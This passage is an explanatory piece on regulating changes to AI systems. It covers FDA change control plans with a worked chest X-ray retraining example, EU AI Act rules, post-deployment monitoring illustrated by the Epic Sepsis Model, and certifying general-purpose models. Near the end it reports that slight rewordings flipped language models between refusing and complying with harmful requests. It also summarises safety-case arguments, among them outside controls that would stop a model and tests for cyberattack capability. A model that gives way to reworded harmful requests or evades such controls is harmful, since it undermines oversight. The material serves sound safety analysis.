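Approval covers the model that the regulator examined, but makers usually want to retrain it when they have more data. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for planned changes in advance. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a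 Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the plan's three parts. The *description of modifications* specifies what will change and how the changed device should perform. The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

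The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then release changes that follow the plan without another review. The FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications, so the maker can't use the plan as general permission to improve the product.

### A retraining example

Suppose the FDA has cleared software that flags adults' chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those images first. The company trained it on images from two makers' X-ray machines and wants to add a third. Its plan could look like this:

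1. *Description.* The company will retrain the network up to twice a year with images from the third maker's machines. The patients, the condition and the purpose stay the same.
2. *Protocol: data.* Three radiologists will label each image. The test images will come from hospitals that supplied no training images.
3. *Protocol: retraining.* The type of network and the training method stay the same.
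4. *Protocol: performance.* The lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the share of collapsed lungs found must be at least 88 per cent. On each maker's machines, the network must find at least 85 per cent. A similar pair of limits covers false alarms.
5. *Protocol: updates.* The company will tell hospitals what has changed and keep the old version ready in case the new one causes problems.
6. *Impact assessment.* The network should improve on the third maker's images but may get worse on the others, so the company will report each maker separately.

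After retraining, the network finds 552 of 600 collapsed lungs in the test images, or 92 per cent. The lower confidence limit is:

0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 600) ≈ 0.90

The network therefore meets the first criterion. But only 60 of the 600 images came from the third maker's machines, and the network found 48 of those, or 80 per cent. If its true rate on these machines were 90 per cent, it would do this badly only about once in 70 tests. Despite its good average, the network fails the second criterion, so the company can't release it under the plan.

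The company could collect more images from the third maker, retrain the model, and test it on new images. It could not simply lower the limit from 85 to 80 per cent, because the FDA authorised the plan with the limit at 85.

### When a change needs new approval

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission. The EU AI Act uses a different test. A provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Applied to the X-ray software, the two tests give similar answers:

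| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that meets every criterion | Release under the plan | No new assessment if the first one covered the change |
| Planned retraining that misses a criterion | Keep the old version or make a new submission | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| Use for children, which the plan did not include | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |
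| New operating system | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it may affect compliance |
| Corrected spelling in a menu | Record in the quality system | No new assessment |

The operating system example comes from the European Commission's *Recital 128*. The recital also exempts changes in systems that keep learning in service, if the provider specified those changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them. The FDA's guidance likewise allows plans for both automatic and manual updates.

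Aviation guidance is stricter because it covers only frozen models and requires a retrained model to have its own evidence. This is reasonable for equipment that may fly for decades in much the same conditions. The same rule could do harm if applied to X-ray software, because hospitals replace their machines, and a model that nobody may update would gradually become less accurate on images from the new ones.

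Approving changes in advance can let small losses in performance accumulate. If a plan lets each version perform one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce performance from 92 to 82 per cent without breaking any rule. A plan should therefore compare every version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed. US law already requires a similar comparison from competitors, who must use the version before any planned changes when they want to show that their own product is equivalent to a device with a change plan.

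Cars face this problem more often because they receive software updates over the internet. Andreasyan and colleagues list the work that follows each update: revalidating the system, checking for functions that have got worse, requalifying the compiler and renewing the evidence. They treat this work as a recurring cost of certification. A carmaker that updates its software every month needs to automate most of it to finish checking each version before the next is ready.

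### What monitoring has to detect

A model with frozen weights can still become less reliable because the conditions in which it is used change. New equipment may produce images unlike those in the training data. The disease the model detects may become rarer or more common. The relation between the inputs and the right answer may change, as when a new disease causes fever without the infection that fever used to indicate. Users may also start to ignore the model's warnings.

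A model can become much less useful when the condition it detects is rarer among the patients it checks, even if its accuracy for sick and healthy patients stays the same. Suppose the X-ray software finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other images. Among 1,000 images with 100 collapsed lungs, it gives 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If a hospital starts using it on routine X-rays, with 20 collapsed lungs per 1,000 images, the software gives 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

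Hospitals notice false alarms quickly, but a missed case may come to light only weeks later or not at all. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the images that the software did not flag. The number of confirmed cases also limits how soon a hospital can notice a decline. A hospital needs about 70 confirmed cases to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the software's detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting a fall when there was none. At ten cases a month, this takes seven months. Pooling results from many hospitals would be faster, but could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

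Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it did worse in use than its developer had reported. The developer's figures showed the model giving a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 63 per cent at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

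In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). A separate study of 24 US hospitals found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent early in the pandemic.

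The gap between 63 per cent and the developer's figures does not prove that the model got worse over time, because the developer tested it on different patients and may have defined sepsis differently. The rise in alerts is a change over time, but it does not measure accuracy. A hospital that had tracked its daily alerts could still have noticed the change within days, long before it had enough confirmed cases to calculate a new detection rate.

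The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can no longer impose a standard plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can fit the plan to their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare results between companies.

### How much carries over to general-purpose models

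A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, accepts almost any text and performs many tasks. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody can divide the rest into cells and count the examples in each, as a developer can for light, weather and distance. Such a model also has no complete specification, because people disagree about how to answer many questions well.

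Test results are less stable too. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time when the form of the request changed slightly. They conclude that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can lead an authority to certify unsafe systems. The experiments show that a score from one wording is unreliable. A tester could reduce this problem by trying many wordings of each request, but would still not know which wordings people will use later.

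Some of the evidence carries over. A developer can review the inference code, keep a record of every version, test each update against earlier results and collect incident reports. A company can also build a narrow-purpose product on a general model. If the product only turns a radiologist's notes into a letter to the patient's doctor, the company can collect representative notes, define what counts as a serious error and measure how often one occurs.

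The AI Act partly takes this approach, because its high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose. A company that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one needs information about the original system. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to share documentation and known limitations and to give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Providers can therefore easily avoid this duty, and a company that ignores the restriction may have to assess a model it knows little about.

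Researchers have also proposed safety cases for the most capable models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- outside controls would stop it
- it is trustworthy although it could cause harm
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

The first argument is the easiest to test. For example, a developer could list the steps of a serious cyberattack, give the model tasks that resemble each step and show that it fails them. This claim is much narrower than general safety, and it holds only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. It also expires when the model, or the tools it can use, become more capable. A developer could borrow the FDA's approach and state in advance which test results would require a new safety case before release.

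### Auditing a developer and certifying a system

An audit of a developer examines how the company works. An auditor might check whether it tested every new model for dangerous abilities, as its published policy promised. The company could pass this audit even if the tests were too easy to reveal such abilities. A certificate for the model would have to cover a specific version and use. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, covers only the organisation, much as certification to ISO 9001 does.

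AI laws so far mostly concern the developer's conduct. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use outside assessors, but does not require an independent audit. In the EU, the 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, appoint independent experts and auditors to monitor compliance. This power covers AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment.

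Some audits do examine a system. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool can complete the audit even if it selects some groups far more often than others. The UN rules for automated driving go further and require both an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and a safety case for the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot substitute good procedures for evidence about the car.
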